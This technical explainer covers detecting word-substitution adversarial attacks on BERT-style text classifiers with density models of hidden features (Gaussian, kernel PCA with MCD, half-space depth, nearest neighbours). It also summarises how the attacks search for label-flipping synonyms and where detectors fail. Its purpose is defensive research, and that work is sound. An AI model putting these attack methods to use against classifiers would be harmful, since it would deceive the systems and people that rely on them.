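# Density-based detection of adversarial text from a model's internal features

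## What is adversarial text, and why look for it in a model's internal features?

Adversarial text is writing that someone has altered so that a language classifier gets it wrong, although a person reads it much as before. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sentence from a film review that a classifier correctly labeled negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." An attack program then changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier labeled the sentence positive.

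One family of defences uses the numbers a classifier computes internally to reach its answer. A density detector fits a probability model to the numbers that ordinary text produces, then flags any input whose numbers are improbable under that model. Building one requires no examples of attacks.

### What counts as adversarial

The usual name for the classifier under attack is the victim model. Write F(x) for the label it gives to a text x, and H(x) for the label a person would give. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, count an altered text x′ as a successful adversarial version of x when

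H(x) = F(x) ≠ F(x′), and Cᵢ(x, x′) = 1 for every constraint i.

The model labels the original text correctly but gives the altered text a different label, and the two texts pass as indistinguishable under every constraint Cᵢ. The formula does not include H(x′), the label a person would give the altered text, so the constraints must ensure that this label is still the original one.

Attacks on images can rely on changes too small to see, but a reader can see any edit to text, so an attack on text needs stated limits. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts these limits into four kinds and illustrates them by breaking each one in a line of Shakespeare. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" changes the meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the grammar. A version full of digits and stray letters has too little overlap with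 the original, measured character by character. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but would make a reader suspect tampering. An edit that preserves the meaning normally preserves the right label too, but a program that dates English prose should change its answer when "why" becomes "wherefore".

Published attacks only partly stay within their limits. When Jin and colleagues had people label original and altered review sentences, the labels agreed 92% of the time. Morris and colleagues asked judges a more specific question about the same attack, whether its edits preserved the meaning, and the average rating was 3.28 on a five-point scale where 4 means "agree". In *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), annotators named the right sentiment for 90 to 96% of the original texts in three collections, but for only 79 to 85% of the altered ones. So in perhaps one text in ten,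 the edits blurred or changed the sentiment itself, and a detector that flags such a text is detecting a damaged sentence as much as a deceptive one.

### How the attacks work

Much of the testing of detectors uses four attacks that replace whole words. Jin and colleagues developed TextFooler, and Morris and colleagues developed a stricter version called TF-adjusted. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, and Garg and Ramakrishnan introduced BAE. All four attacks search by submitting text to the victim model and reading the label and confidence it returns, and they need no other access to the model.

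TextFooler first ranks the words in a text by how much deleting each one lowers the probability of the correct label. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it gathers up to 50 near-synonyms. It discards those that are a different part of speech, then those that change the sentence's meaning too much according to a separate similarity model. If any remaining candidate changes the predicted label, the search ends. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves to the next word.

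PWWS ranks words differently, combining a word's importance with how much replacing it with its best synonym hurts the classifier's prediction. It takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and may also replace a name with another of the same type. BAE masks a word and uses BERT, a language model that many classifiers are built on, to predict replacements. Some variants of BAE also insert extra words. Because BERT's predictions depend on the surrounding sentence, the results read more naturally. From "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler made "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", and BAE made "This movie offers enough delights and surprises".

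Yoo and colleagues ran all four against a BERT classifier trained on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. The similarity thresholds in the table are cosine similarities, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

| Attack | Source of new words | Minimum similarity | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | word vectors tuned for synonyms | words 0.5, sentences 0.84 | 99% | 558 |
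| PWWS | WordNet | none | 97% | 1,681 |
| BAE | BERT's proposals for a blanked-out word | sentences 0.94 | 64% | 455 |
| TF-adjusted | as TextFooler | words 0.9, sentences 0.98 | 11% | 298 |

TF-adjusted uses the same search as TextFooler, but Morris and colleagues added a grammar checker and raised the thresholds until judges agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on each of five datasets. A high success rate may therefore be due more to loose limits than to a clever search.

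Character-level attacks misspell words so that the model does not recognise them but a human reader mentally corrects them. Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, consider such attacks unlikely in practice because spelling and grammar tools catch them easily. Work on detection has focused mostly on word-level attacks.

These attacks normally stop as soon as the label flips, which matters for understanding what the detectors pick up. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the classifier labelled a film review positive with 96.72% confidence. After the program changed "funny" to "laughable", the classifier labelled it negative with 74.78% confidence, and the search stopped.

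### What a text classifier computes

A BERT-style classifier splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Each layer takes the output of the one below and mixes in information from the other tokens, so "poor" gets a different vector in "poor service" than in "poor people". The BERT model that Jin and colleagues attacked has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

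The vector that a layer computes for an input makes up the hidden features at that layer. To classify a whole text the model needs one vector for all of it, and it commonly takes the one belonging to a marker at the start of the text. The penultimate layer is the last layer of hidden features before the class scores. Call its output f(x). Each class c has a weight vector w(c) and a constant b(c), and the score of the class, its logit, is

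logit(c) = w(c) · f(x) + b(c).

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P(c | x) = exp(logit(c)) / Σ exp(logit(k)), with the sum running over all classes k.

Logits of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" give probabilities of 88% and 12%. The model predicts the class with the highest probability. That probability, called the maximum softmax probability, often serves as a measure of the model's confidence.

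With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. The last step thus reduces 768 numbers to one, and the features could move in 767 independent directions without changing either probability. An input could be far from anything in the training data and still get a 99% probability of being positive. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, give much the same reason for preferring hidden features to softmax outputs: an abnormal input far from the boundary between classes can receive high confidence.

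### The low-density hypothesis

During training, the features of clean texts form roughly one cluster per class in the 768-dimensional space. An altered text that fools the model must leave the region of its own class, and density-based detection relies on the hypothesis that it lands where clean training text is rare. Yoo and colleagues add that the probability of raw sentences is hard to model, whereas the features are already a compact summary of the input, and that whoever runs the victim model can usually obtain its training text.

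The idea is older than adversarial examples. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, considered industrial users who could not show that a trained network would remain reliable in routine use. Bishop described input that differed significantly from the training data as an important source of errors, and proposed a quantitative way to measure how novel an input is. These inputs were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, but nobody was trying to deceive the network.

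Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to adversarial images in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They assumed that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. Earlier work had shown that carefully moving an image along this surface can change its class. They reasoned that an adversarial change must push the image off the surface, because it leaves the true class the same. This is an intuition, not a proof, since small movements along the surface can also leave the class the same. The argument is weaker still for text, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning and is still a sentence somebody might have written.

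Their detector takes the hidden features of the last layer and computes a kernel density, which is in effect a count of nearby training examples, with closer ones weighted more. It counts only examples of the class the model predicted. They followed an attack on handwritten digits step by step. The density under the true class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two curves usually crossed near the point where the label changed. If an attack moves the image very close to examples of the wrong class, its density may look normal, so they added a second signal for these cases, based on the model's uncertainty.

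A year later, Lee and colleagues fitted a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, to each class instead of counting neighbours. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from a class mean in units of the spread of clean data in each direction. On a standard collection of small photographs, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, their method caught 95.8% of the images from one strong attack, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier detector.

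It was not obvious that these methods would work on text, which is a sequence of separate words rather than a fixed-size grid of continuous values like an image. Raina and Gales found that image detectors did not transfer well to text classifiers. In the same year, Yoo and colleagues kept the Gaussian clouds but fitted them differently to reduce the influence of outliers and redundant features. They called this method robust density estimation (RDE) and released it with a benchmark covering the four word-level attacks.

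### Detecting an attack or correcting the answer

A defender can try to label adversarial text correctly or only to detect it. Detection leaves the trained model unchanged, while correct labeling usually requires changing the victim model, for example by training it on adversarial texts. According to Yoo and colleagues, this retraining usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) argue in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* that robust training also covers only certain kinds of attack and leaves the model open to others.

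Yoo and colleagues argue that for some uses, detecting adversarial text is also a better goal than labelling it correctly. A company that classifies thousands of reviews wants to learn what its customers think. The author of an adversarial review is not one of those customers, so even a correct label would distort the total, and it makes more sense to discard the review. Colombo and colleagues believe that practitioners usually prefer to discard such text rather than correct it, a strategy they trace back to work from 1957.

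The argument holds where individual inputs can be discarded. An opinion survey can lose some genuine reviews, provided the loss does not skew the results. But a complaints service would have to pass flagged messages to a person, because it cannot drop a customer's message for unusual wording. The argument also applies to failed attacks, which leave the label unchanged, since they do not express a customer's opinion any more than successful ones do. The main tests, however, exclude failed attacks.

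### Measuring a detector

A density detector produces a score for each input, and its user chooses the threshold beyond which an input counts as suspicious. Yoo and colleagues set theirs so that it flagged 10% of clean texts. At that setting RDE flagged 96.6% of TextFooler's successful alterations of IMDB reviews, with BERT as the victim model. For 1,000 texts of each kind, those rates give the following counts:

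| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 adversarial texts | 966 | 34 |
| 1,000 clean texts | 100 | 900 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags, here 96.6%. The false positive rate is the share of clean texts that it flags, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are adversarial, here 966 out of 1,066, or 90.6%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which comes to 93.5%, the figure the paper reports. Lee and colleagues instead count clean inputs as the positives, so a true positive rate of 95% in their tables is a false positive rate of 5% by the definitions above.

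Precision and F1 depend on how common attacks are. With 9,000 clean texts instead of 1,000, the same detector at the same threshold would raise 900 false alarms alongside its 966 hits, and precision would drop to 52%. If one text in a thousand were adversarial, more than 99% of flags would be false. Yoo and colleagues saw this effect for TF-adjusted, where F1 fell from 95.0% to 73.7% when clean texts outnumbered adversarial ones by about nine to one.

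The AUC in the same comparison fell only from 98.7% to 98.6%. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it gives weight to thresholds that produce far more false alarms than anyone would accept. On SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, a plain Gaussian detector reached an AUC of 78.4% against PWWS but flagged only 23.2% of the adversarial texts when the false positive rate was held at 10%.

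## How is a density fitted to hidden features?

Many density detectors fit a Gaussian to each class's clean features. The Gaussian has a mean, which is the centre of those features, and a covariance, a matrix that describes how widely they spread in each direction. Other detectors assume no particular shape and work directly from the training points.

### One Gaussian per class

Building and using a Gaussian detector takes four steps.

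1. Run labelled clean training texts through the victim model and store the hidden features z of each one, usually from the penultimate layer.
2. For each class c, compute the mean μ(c) and the covariance Σ(c) of the features.
3. Run a new text through the model, note the predicted class, and compute the density of the new features under that class's Gaussian.
4. Flag the text if the density is below a threshold, which clean texts help to set.

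With D features, the density is

p(z | c) = (2π)^(−D/2) · det(Σ(c))^(−1/2) · exp(−½ d²(z, c)),

where d² is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d²(z, c) = (z − μ(c))ᵀ Σ(c)⁻¹ (z − μ(c)).

Within one class, only d² varies from text to text, so a lower density always means a larger distance. Multiplying by the inverse covariance Σ(c)⁻¹ amounts to dividing by the spread of the clean data.

If two uncorrelated features have mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.01, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) from the mean is a²/4 + b²/0.01. The squared distance is 9/4 = 2.25 for (3, 0) and 0.25/0.01 = 25 for (0, 0.5), even though (0, 0.5) is six times closer to the mean in Euclidean distance. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.1, so (3, 0) is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and (0, 0.5) is five. The Gaussian density at (0, 0.5) is about 87,000 times lower than at (3, 0).

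Real features are correlated, but a rotation of the axes removes the correlation. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, used the distance to find requests that a dialogue system was not built to handle. They write it in the rotated form

d²(z, c) = Σ yᵢ² / λᵢ,

where yᵢ is the displacement from the class mean along the i-th rotated axis, and λᵢ is the variance of the clean data along that axis. The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. In their tests the Mahalanobis distance separated familiar from unfamiliar requests far better than ordinary distance did, and Lee and colleagues found the same ordering for images.

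Detectors differ in which class they measure distance from. Lee and colleagues use the nearest class, whereas Yoo and colleagues use the class the victim model predicts. These are the same for most clean texts. They can differ for an adversarial text whose label has only just flipped, because its features may still be closer to those of its original class. Its distance to the nearest class could then look normal while its distance to the predicted class is large.

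### A shared covariance or one for each class

Lee and colleagues gave each class its own mean but fitted a single covariance to all classes together. They chose this because of a link with the softmax layer. Suppose that the classes really are Gaussian clouds with a common covariance Σ, and that a share π(c) of all texts belongs to class c. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given the features is proportional to π(c) · exp(−½ d²(z, c)). The squared distance expands to

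zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2 μ(c)ᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ(c)ᵀΣ⁻¹μ(c).

The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. What remains is exp(w(c) · z + b(c)), with

w(c) = Σ⁻¹μ(c) and b(c) = log π(c) − ½ μ(c)ᵀΣ⁻¹μ(c).

This is exactly the form of a softmax classifier, so Lee and colleagues reasoned that the features of a trained one might follow such Gaussians.

This argument motivates the Gaussian assumption but doesn't prove it, since clouds of other shapes can lead to the same softmax formula. The term that cancels also grows as an input moves away from all the classes, so a good softmax layer is no evidence that the Gaussians are right far from the data. Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as using the softmax layer. But classification accuracy depends mostly on how well the Gaussians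 fit between the clouds, while detection depends on how well they fit at the outer edges.

The amount of data often determines whether each class can have its own covariance matrix. A covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 distinct entries. One dataset that Podolskiy and colleagues used had 15,000 training requests in 150 classes, or about 100 per class. A hundred points vary in at most 99 directions around their mean, so a separate covariance for each class would have had zero variance in at least 669 directions. Pooling the classes to estimate one shared covariance avoids this. Podolskiy and colleagues also tried a version with a single mean for all the data, which lost less accuracy when they reduced the training data.

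A film-review classifier has only two classes and thousands of reviews for each, so Yoo and colleagues could fit a separate covariance per class. Separate covariances let one class be more spread out than the other, or stretch in a different direction. But the link with the softmax layer no longer holds, because the quadratic terms differ between classes and do not cancel.

### Why the plain fit fails in 768 dimensions

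Even a few thousand texts per class is a small sample for a matrix of this size. A note in Debian's *_elliptic_envelope.py*, the code for a Gaussian outlier detector from a popular Python library, recommends having more samples than the square of the number of features, which for 768 features means more than 589,824 texts.

Yoo and colleagues examined the covariance matrices of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text, and found that the smallest eigenvalues were near 10⁻¹². Clean texts therefore have a standard deviation of about one millionth along the corresponding directions. If the estimated mean is wrong by 0.001 along one of them, the squared error is 10⁻⁶, and dividing it by 10⁻¹² adds a million to the squared distance. With a perfect fit, the average squared distance of a clean text would be 768, so this one direction would outweigh all the others combined.

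Yoo and colleagues drew 16,384 samples from a simulated 768-dimensional Gaussian and still found a relative error of about 0.001 in the mean. That figure is for the mean as a whole, and random sampling would cause a much smaller error along a direction where the data hardly vary. A displacement of 0.001 along such a direction more probably arises because the fitted direction is slightly wrong, or because new texts differ a little from the training texts in some respect where the training texts were all alike. In either case, a harmless difference can make a clean text look extremely unusual.

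Yoo and colleagues suspect that redundant features cause the tiny eigenvalues. If one feature is almost a combination of others, the features vary very little in some direction. Training the classifier may also contribute. Podolskiy and colleagues found that the features of known requests clustered tightly around their class means, so a few dimensions described them well.

When the covariance matrix is singular, a common fix is to use the pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions with zero variance instead of dividing by zero. According to *Igeood* (2022), the covariance in Lee and colleagues' method is often singular, which makes the pseudo-inverse necessary. The result depends on the cutoff below which the software treats a variance as zero. A direction with variance just above the cutoff has a very large influence on the distance, but would be ignored if its variance were slightly lower.

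Outliers in the training data cause a separate problem. When Yoo and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, a few training texts were in the middle of the wrong class, and many others were further out than a Gaussian would predict. Such points shift the mean and inflate the covariance, which makes unusual inputs look less unusual. Statisticians call this masking. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) illustrates it with 13 chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances flagged none of the wines, but distances from a fit that resists outliers made seven stand out clearly.

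### Compressing the features with kernel PCA

RDE, the method of Yoo and colleagues, addresses the two problems by first compressing the features of all classes together from 768 dimensions to 100, then fitting an outlier-resistant Gaussian to each class. To score a new text, it compresses the text's features in the same way and computes their density under the predicted class's Gaussian.

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) would rotate the axes, keep the 100 directions in which the training texts vary most, and drop the rest, including those with tiny eigenvalues. RDE uses kernel PCA, which can also follow curved patterns. It starts from the similarity between pairs of feature vectors,

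k(z, z′) = exp(−γ ‖z − z′‖²),

which is 1 when the two vectors coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant γ determines how fast it falls. Kernel PCA computes this similarity for every pair of training texts, centres the resulting table, and finds the 100 patterns that account for most of its variation. Each pattern is a set of weights, one for each training text. A new input's coordinate on a pattern is the weighted sum of its centred similarities to all the training texts.

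The table of similarities grows with the square of the number of texts, so Yoo and colleagues used a sample of 8,000 training texts, which already requires 64 million similarities. Capturing curved patterns seems to justify the extra computation. On IMDB with BERT, a Gaussian fitted after kernel PCA flagged 96.3% of TextFooler's adversarial texts, compared with 89.5% after ordinary PCA.

Kernel PCA also maps all inputs far from every training text to almost the same point in the compressed space, because their similarity to each training text is near 0. As an input moves farther away, its Mahalanobis distance would grow without limit in the original space, but after kernel PCA it levels off. Whether RDE flags these inputs depends on how far that common point is from the cloud of the predicted class. RDE also misses any trace that an attack leaves only in the discarded dimensions.

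### Fitting the tightest subset

RDE fits its Gaussians with the Minimum Covariance Determinant (MCD), a method from 1984. Out of N points, MCD finds the h points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and it estimates the mean and covariance from those points alone. The square root of the determinant is proportional to the volume of the ellipsoid that describes the points' spread, so MCD picks the tightest subset of size h.

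In one dimension, this means the subset with the smallest variance. The values 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 60 have a mean of 18.7, and 60 is only about two standard deviations from it because 60 itself inflates the standard deviation. The four values with the smallest variance are 9, 10, 10 and 11. Their mean is 10, and 60 is more than sixty of their standard deviations away from it.

Yoo and colleagues kept the default size, which is a fraction

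(N + P + 1) / (2N)

of the points, where P is the number of dimensions. A sample of 8,000 texts gives N = 4,000 if there are two equally common classes. With P = 100, the fraction is 4,101/8,000, or about 51%, which means 2,050 texts. With four equally common classes, N would be 2,000 and the fraction 52.5%.

Hubert and colleagues describe this as the most robust choice. With 4,000 texts in 100 dimensions, someone would have to replace 1,950 of them with arbitrary values before the estimates became useless. No estimator that adapts correctly when the data are rotated or rescaled can tolerate more.

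There are far too many subsets of 2,050 texts to try them all, so an algorithm called FastMCD searches for a good one:

1. Pick 101 texts at random, one more than the number of dimensions, and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Measure the Mahalanobis distance of all 4,000 texts from this fit and keep the 2,050 closest.
3. Compute a new mean and covariance from those 2,050, and repeat from step 2 until the subset stops changing.

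The determinant never rises from one round to the next, so the search always ends, but it may not find the subset with the smallest determinant. FastMCD therefore starts from many random subsets, runs two rounds on each, and continues with only the ten best. Yoo and colleagues report that estimating RDE's parameters takes about 25 seconds.

Using only half the points wastes data if most of them are sound. For Gaussian data with ten features, Hubert and colleagues put the efficiency of the estimated variances at 20.5%, so MCD needs about five times as many points as the ordinary estimate to be equally precise. A re-weighting step raises the efficiency to 82%. It measures every point's distance from the initial fit, keeps all points within a cutoff that 97.5% of Gaussian data would meet, and re-estimates the mean and covariance from those points. Yoo and colleagues used scikit-learn, whose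 MCD routine, *MinCovDet*, includes this step. RDE may therefore fit its final Gaussian to far more than 51% of the texts.

*Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (Li and Jin, 2026) shows that the size of the initial subset still matters after re-weighting. With measurements of 100 counterfeit banknotes, re-weighting kept 79 notes when the initial subset had 53, and 82 when it had 75. Li and Jin propose enlarging the subset step by step and tracking the distance of the nearest point outside it. That distance rises while the subset takes in ordinary points and falls once the subset starts to absorb a separate group, so they stop at the first clear peak. For the counterfeit notes, the peak came at 85. RDE may need such a rule less. When Yoo and colleagues varied the fraction and the number of dimensions for TextFooler's attacks on BERT and IMDB,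 detection stayed fairly stable over a wide range.

MCD works best on a single compact cloud with many points per dimension, so RDE compresses the features first and fits each class separately. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the routine is likely to fail on data with several clusters. If two classes were pooled, the tightest half of the points could all come from one class. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five points per dimension, which 4,000 texts easily provide in 100 dimensions but barely provide in 768. Under the stricter advice to have more samples than the square of the number of features, even RDE, with 100 dimensions, would need over 10,000 texts per class.

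### Setting the threshold

If the compressed features exactly followed a 100-dimensional Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, the threshold could be calculated from theory. Each of the 100 terms yᵢ²/λᵢ in the squared distance would be the square of a standard normal variable, which has mean 1 and variance 2. Their sum would follow a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, which has mean 100, variance 200 and standard deviation of about 14.1. Ten per cent of clean texts would have a squared distance above 118.5. A normal approximation gives nearly the same value, 100 + 1.28 × 14.1 ≈ 118.

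Real features have thicker tails than a Gaussian, and the mean and covariance are only estimates. Small errors add up over 100 dimensions. If the fit underestimated every variance by a factor of 1.1, all squared distances would be 10% too large, and a threshold of 118.5 would flag about 28% of clean texts instead of 10%. Hubert and colleagues note that chi-squared cutoffs for MCD distances often flag too many points.

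Setting the threshold empirically is safer. The user scores a set of clean texts, ranks them and places the threshold so that the desired share is flagged as suspicious. With 1,000 clean texts and a target of 10%, the threshold goes between the 100th and 101st most suspicious texts. The actual false positive rate will typically differ from 10% by about one percentage point, because 1,000 texts are only a sample. The texts should not come from the training set, since both the victim model and the Gaussian were fitted to it. They should also resemble the texts the detector will be used on.

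RDE scores a text by its density rather than its distance, which matters when all classes share one threshold. The density includes the determinant of the class's covariance, so a more spread-out class has lower densities at any given distance. Suppose one class has standard deviations 10% larger than another's in each of the 100 dimensions. This lowers the density of its texts as much as adding 19 to their squared distance would, which is more than the squared distance's standard deviation of 14.1 among clean texts. The detector would raise more false alarms for the more varied class. A separate threshold for each class would even out the false-alarm rates.

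### Half-space mass depth

Colombo and colleagues used half-space mass depth instead of a Gaussian in their detector, LAROUSSE. Depth measures how central a point is in a cloud of data. A flat cut divides the space into two half-spaces, and a central point is usually on the side with more of the data. A point's half-space mass depth is the average share of the data on its side over many random cuts.

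LAROUSSE works directly on the features, with no compression beforehand. For each class, it prepares 10,000 cuts as follows:

1. Draw 32 training texts of the class at random.
2. Draw a random direction u, with all directions equally likely, and compute the projection u · z of each text's features z.
3. Find the range between the smallest and largest projections, and place a cut at a random point in the middle half of it.
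4. Store the direction, the position of the cut, and the share of the 32 texts on each side.

To score a new text, LAROUSSE takes the cuts of the predicted class, finds which side of each cut the text's features are on, and averages the shares stored for those sides. It flags the text as adversarial if the average is low.

For example, if the 32 projections along one direction run from −4 to 4, the cut can be anywhere between −2 and 2. Suppose the cut is at 1 and 24 of the texts are below it. A new text that projects to 0.3 then receives 0.75 from this cut. One that projects to 6 or 60 receives 0.25, since only the side of the cut matters.

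This procedure does not estimate or invert a covariance matrix, so tiny eigenvalues cannot make the score extremely large, and the data need not be Gaussian. The score changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient, which Colombo and colleagues regard as an obstacle to some attackers.

Averaging over random directions makes half-space mass depth less sensitive to deviations in directions where clean texts hardly vary. This protects the detector from meaningless deviations in those directions, but it also hides meaningful ones. In the earlier example with variances 4 and 0.01, the point (0, 0.5) is much more unusual than (3, 0) by Mahalanobis distance, but less unusual by half-space mass depth. Along a direction at 45 degrees to both axes, the cloud has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The point (3, 0) projects to 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, while (0, 0.5) projects to only a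 quarter of one. The point (3, 0) is the more extreme of the two in nearly nine out of ten directions.

Some other kinds of depth avoid this, including the projection depth that Li and Jin use. It measures how far a point is from the median in each direction, in units of the typical deviation in that direction, and uses the direction in which the point is most extreme. By that measure (0, 0.5) is again less central than (3, 0). Li and Jin use the deepest points as a quick approximation to the MCD subset. They try only a limited number of random directions, which in hundreds of dimensions could easily miss the few that matter.

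Colombo and colleagues also compared computing times on simulated Gaussian data and found that half-space mass depth was faster than the Mahalanobis distance. But they timed the scoring of one point against a whole dataset, which includes fitting the covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis distance. A deployed detector inverts that matrix only once. After that, scoring a text with 768 features takes about 590,000 multiplications with the Mahalanobis distance, while half-space mass depth needs 7.7 million to project the text onto 10,000 directions.

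### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A detector can also keep the training features without fitting a model. It scores a new text by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the clean texts, often only those in the predicted class. A large distance means the text is in a sparse region. This method can handle a distribution of any shape, including one with several clusters, but the detector has to store the features and search them for every new text. A variant called the local outlier factor compares the density around the text with the density around its neighbours, which helps when some parts of the distribution are naturally sparser than others.

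With enough data, the distance to the nearest training points reflects the shape of the cloud without a covariance matrix. In the two-feature example, with 1,000 training points, the nearest neighbour of (3, 0) would typically be about 0.03 away and that of (0, 0.5) about 0.3, so (0, 0.5) ranks as more unusual, as it does under the Mahalanobis distance. But a few thousand texts are spread much more thinly across 768 dimensions. Even a clean text may be far from its nearest neighbours, in which case a small deviation in a narrow direction adds almost nothing to the distance.

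## How well do the detectors catch attacks that ignore them?

Most published tests use static attacks, which target the victim model and ignore any detector. On reviews and news items, RDE usually flags about 90% or more of the adversarial texts at a false positive rate of 10%. On single sentences, it misses between a quarter and a half of them. In these tests, about half of the texts are adversarial and every attack has succeeded. The detectors look much less useful when attacks are rare or often fail.

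### Four attacks on two victim models

Yoo and colleagues built their benchmark from IMDB film reviews, single sentences from SST-2, Yelp restaurant reviews, and AG-News items in four topics. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adjusted. On SST-2, TF-adjusted succeeded only about 80 times in 1,700 attempts, which was too few for a test and left 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model.

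For each combination, they drew two separate groups of test texts. They attacked the correctly classified texts in one group and kept the successful attacks as adversarial examples. They left the other group unaltered and took roughly the same number of clean texts from it, including some that the classifier got wrong without any attack. They repeated this with three random samples and averaged the results.

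The table gives the percentage of adversarial texts that RDE flagged with BERT as the victim model, at a false positive rate of 10%. The figures in brackets are for a plain Gaussian, fitted to each class without kernel PCA or MCD.

| Collection | Median length | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 161 words | 96.6 (86.3) | 87.8 (75.7) | 93.8 (81.8) | 98.8 (88.3) |
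| Yelp | 152 words | 97.9 (41.3) | 92.7 (41.8) | 97.1 (42.3) | 99.8 (38.5) |
| AG-News | 44 words | 95.8 (77.8) | 88.7 (70.4) | 96.6 (72.7) | 98.2 (71.0) |
| SST-2 | 16 words | 66.1 (33.3) | 54.3 (23.2) | 48.0 (32.6) | not tested |

Yoo and colleagues suggest that detection may be poor on SST-2 because its sentences are short. An attack on a long review usually has to change many words, which makes the review's features more likely to differ from those of clean text. Length cannot be the only factor, since RDE does about as well on AG-News as on IMDB, whose texts are nearly four times as long. The pattern is similar with RoBERTa, where detection on SST-2 ranges from 52.0% for BAE to 74.1% for TextFooler.

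For TextFooler attacks on BERT, the detection rate differs by 30.5 points between IMDB and SST-2, but AUC differs by only 10 points (97.7% on IMDB and 87.7% on SST-2).

RDE had a higher AUC than all three rival methods in 29 of the 30 combinations. The first rival was the plain Gaussian. The second was GPT-2 perplexity, which measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts a text. It flagged only 48.7% of TextFooler's alterations of IMDB reviews and 27.0% of BAE's, which read more naturally. The third was FGWS, a 2021 method that replaces rare words with more common synonyms and checks how much the classifier's confidence changes. Unlike RDE, FGWS needs examples of each attack to decide which words count as rare.

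FGWS had the highest AUC in the remaining combination, PWWS on SST-2 with BERT, by 86.7% to 86.6%. At a false positive rate of 10%, however, it flagged 79.9% of the adversarial texts there, while RDE flagged 54.3%. FGWS also flagged more texts than RDE in four other combinations, all with PWWS. PWWS has no similarity limit, so it probably picks more of the rare words that FGWS looks for.

FGWS did much worse on the more careful attacks. On IMDB with BERT, it flagged 84.6% of TextFooler's texts but only 62.1% of BAE's and 72.6% of TF-adjusted's. RDE flagged more of TF-adjusted's texts than of TextFooler's, although TF-adjusted limits changes to meaning and grammar more strictly. So an edit that readers are less likely to notice can be just as easy to detect from the hidden features.

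Yoo and colleagues also tried an attack that misspells words. RDE's AUC was between 90.9% and 92.9% on IMDB and AG-News, lower than for any word-level attack on those collections. RDE still did better than the plain Gaussian, whose AUC fell to 77.5% for RoBERTa on AG-News.

### What the robust steps contribute

On IMDB, nearly all of RDE's advantage over the plain Gaussian comes from kernel PCA. Against TextFooler with BERT, kernel PCA raised detection from 86.3% to 96.3%, and MCD added only 0.3 points. MCD helped more in harder cases. For PWWS on SST-2 with RoBERTa, detection rose from 33.1% to 53.1% with kernel PCA and to 67.7% with both steps. For BAE on AG-News with RoBERTa, it rose from 68.1% to 77.8% with kernel PCA and to 89.3% with both.

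MCD did not always help. On AG-News, it lowered the AUC against TextFooler and PWWS by at most 0.9 points for both victim models. Some of the outliers it discards may be valid examples of unusual news.

The plain Gaussian failed on Yelp with BERT. Its AUC was 66.5% against TextFooler, compared with 96.4% for RDE, and at most 67.5% against the other attacks. With RoBERTa on the same collection, its AUC was between 94.5% and 96.3%. Both models had covariance matrices with extremely small eigenvalues, so these alone do not explain why the detector failed only with BERT. A user without examples of attacks could check the false positive rate on clean texts, but would not learn from this that the detector misses most adversarial texts.

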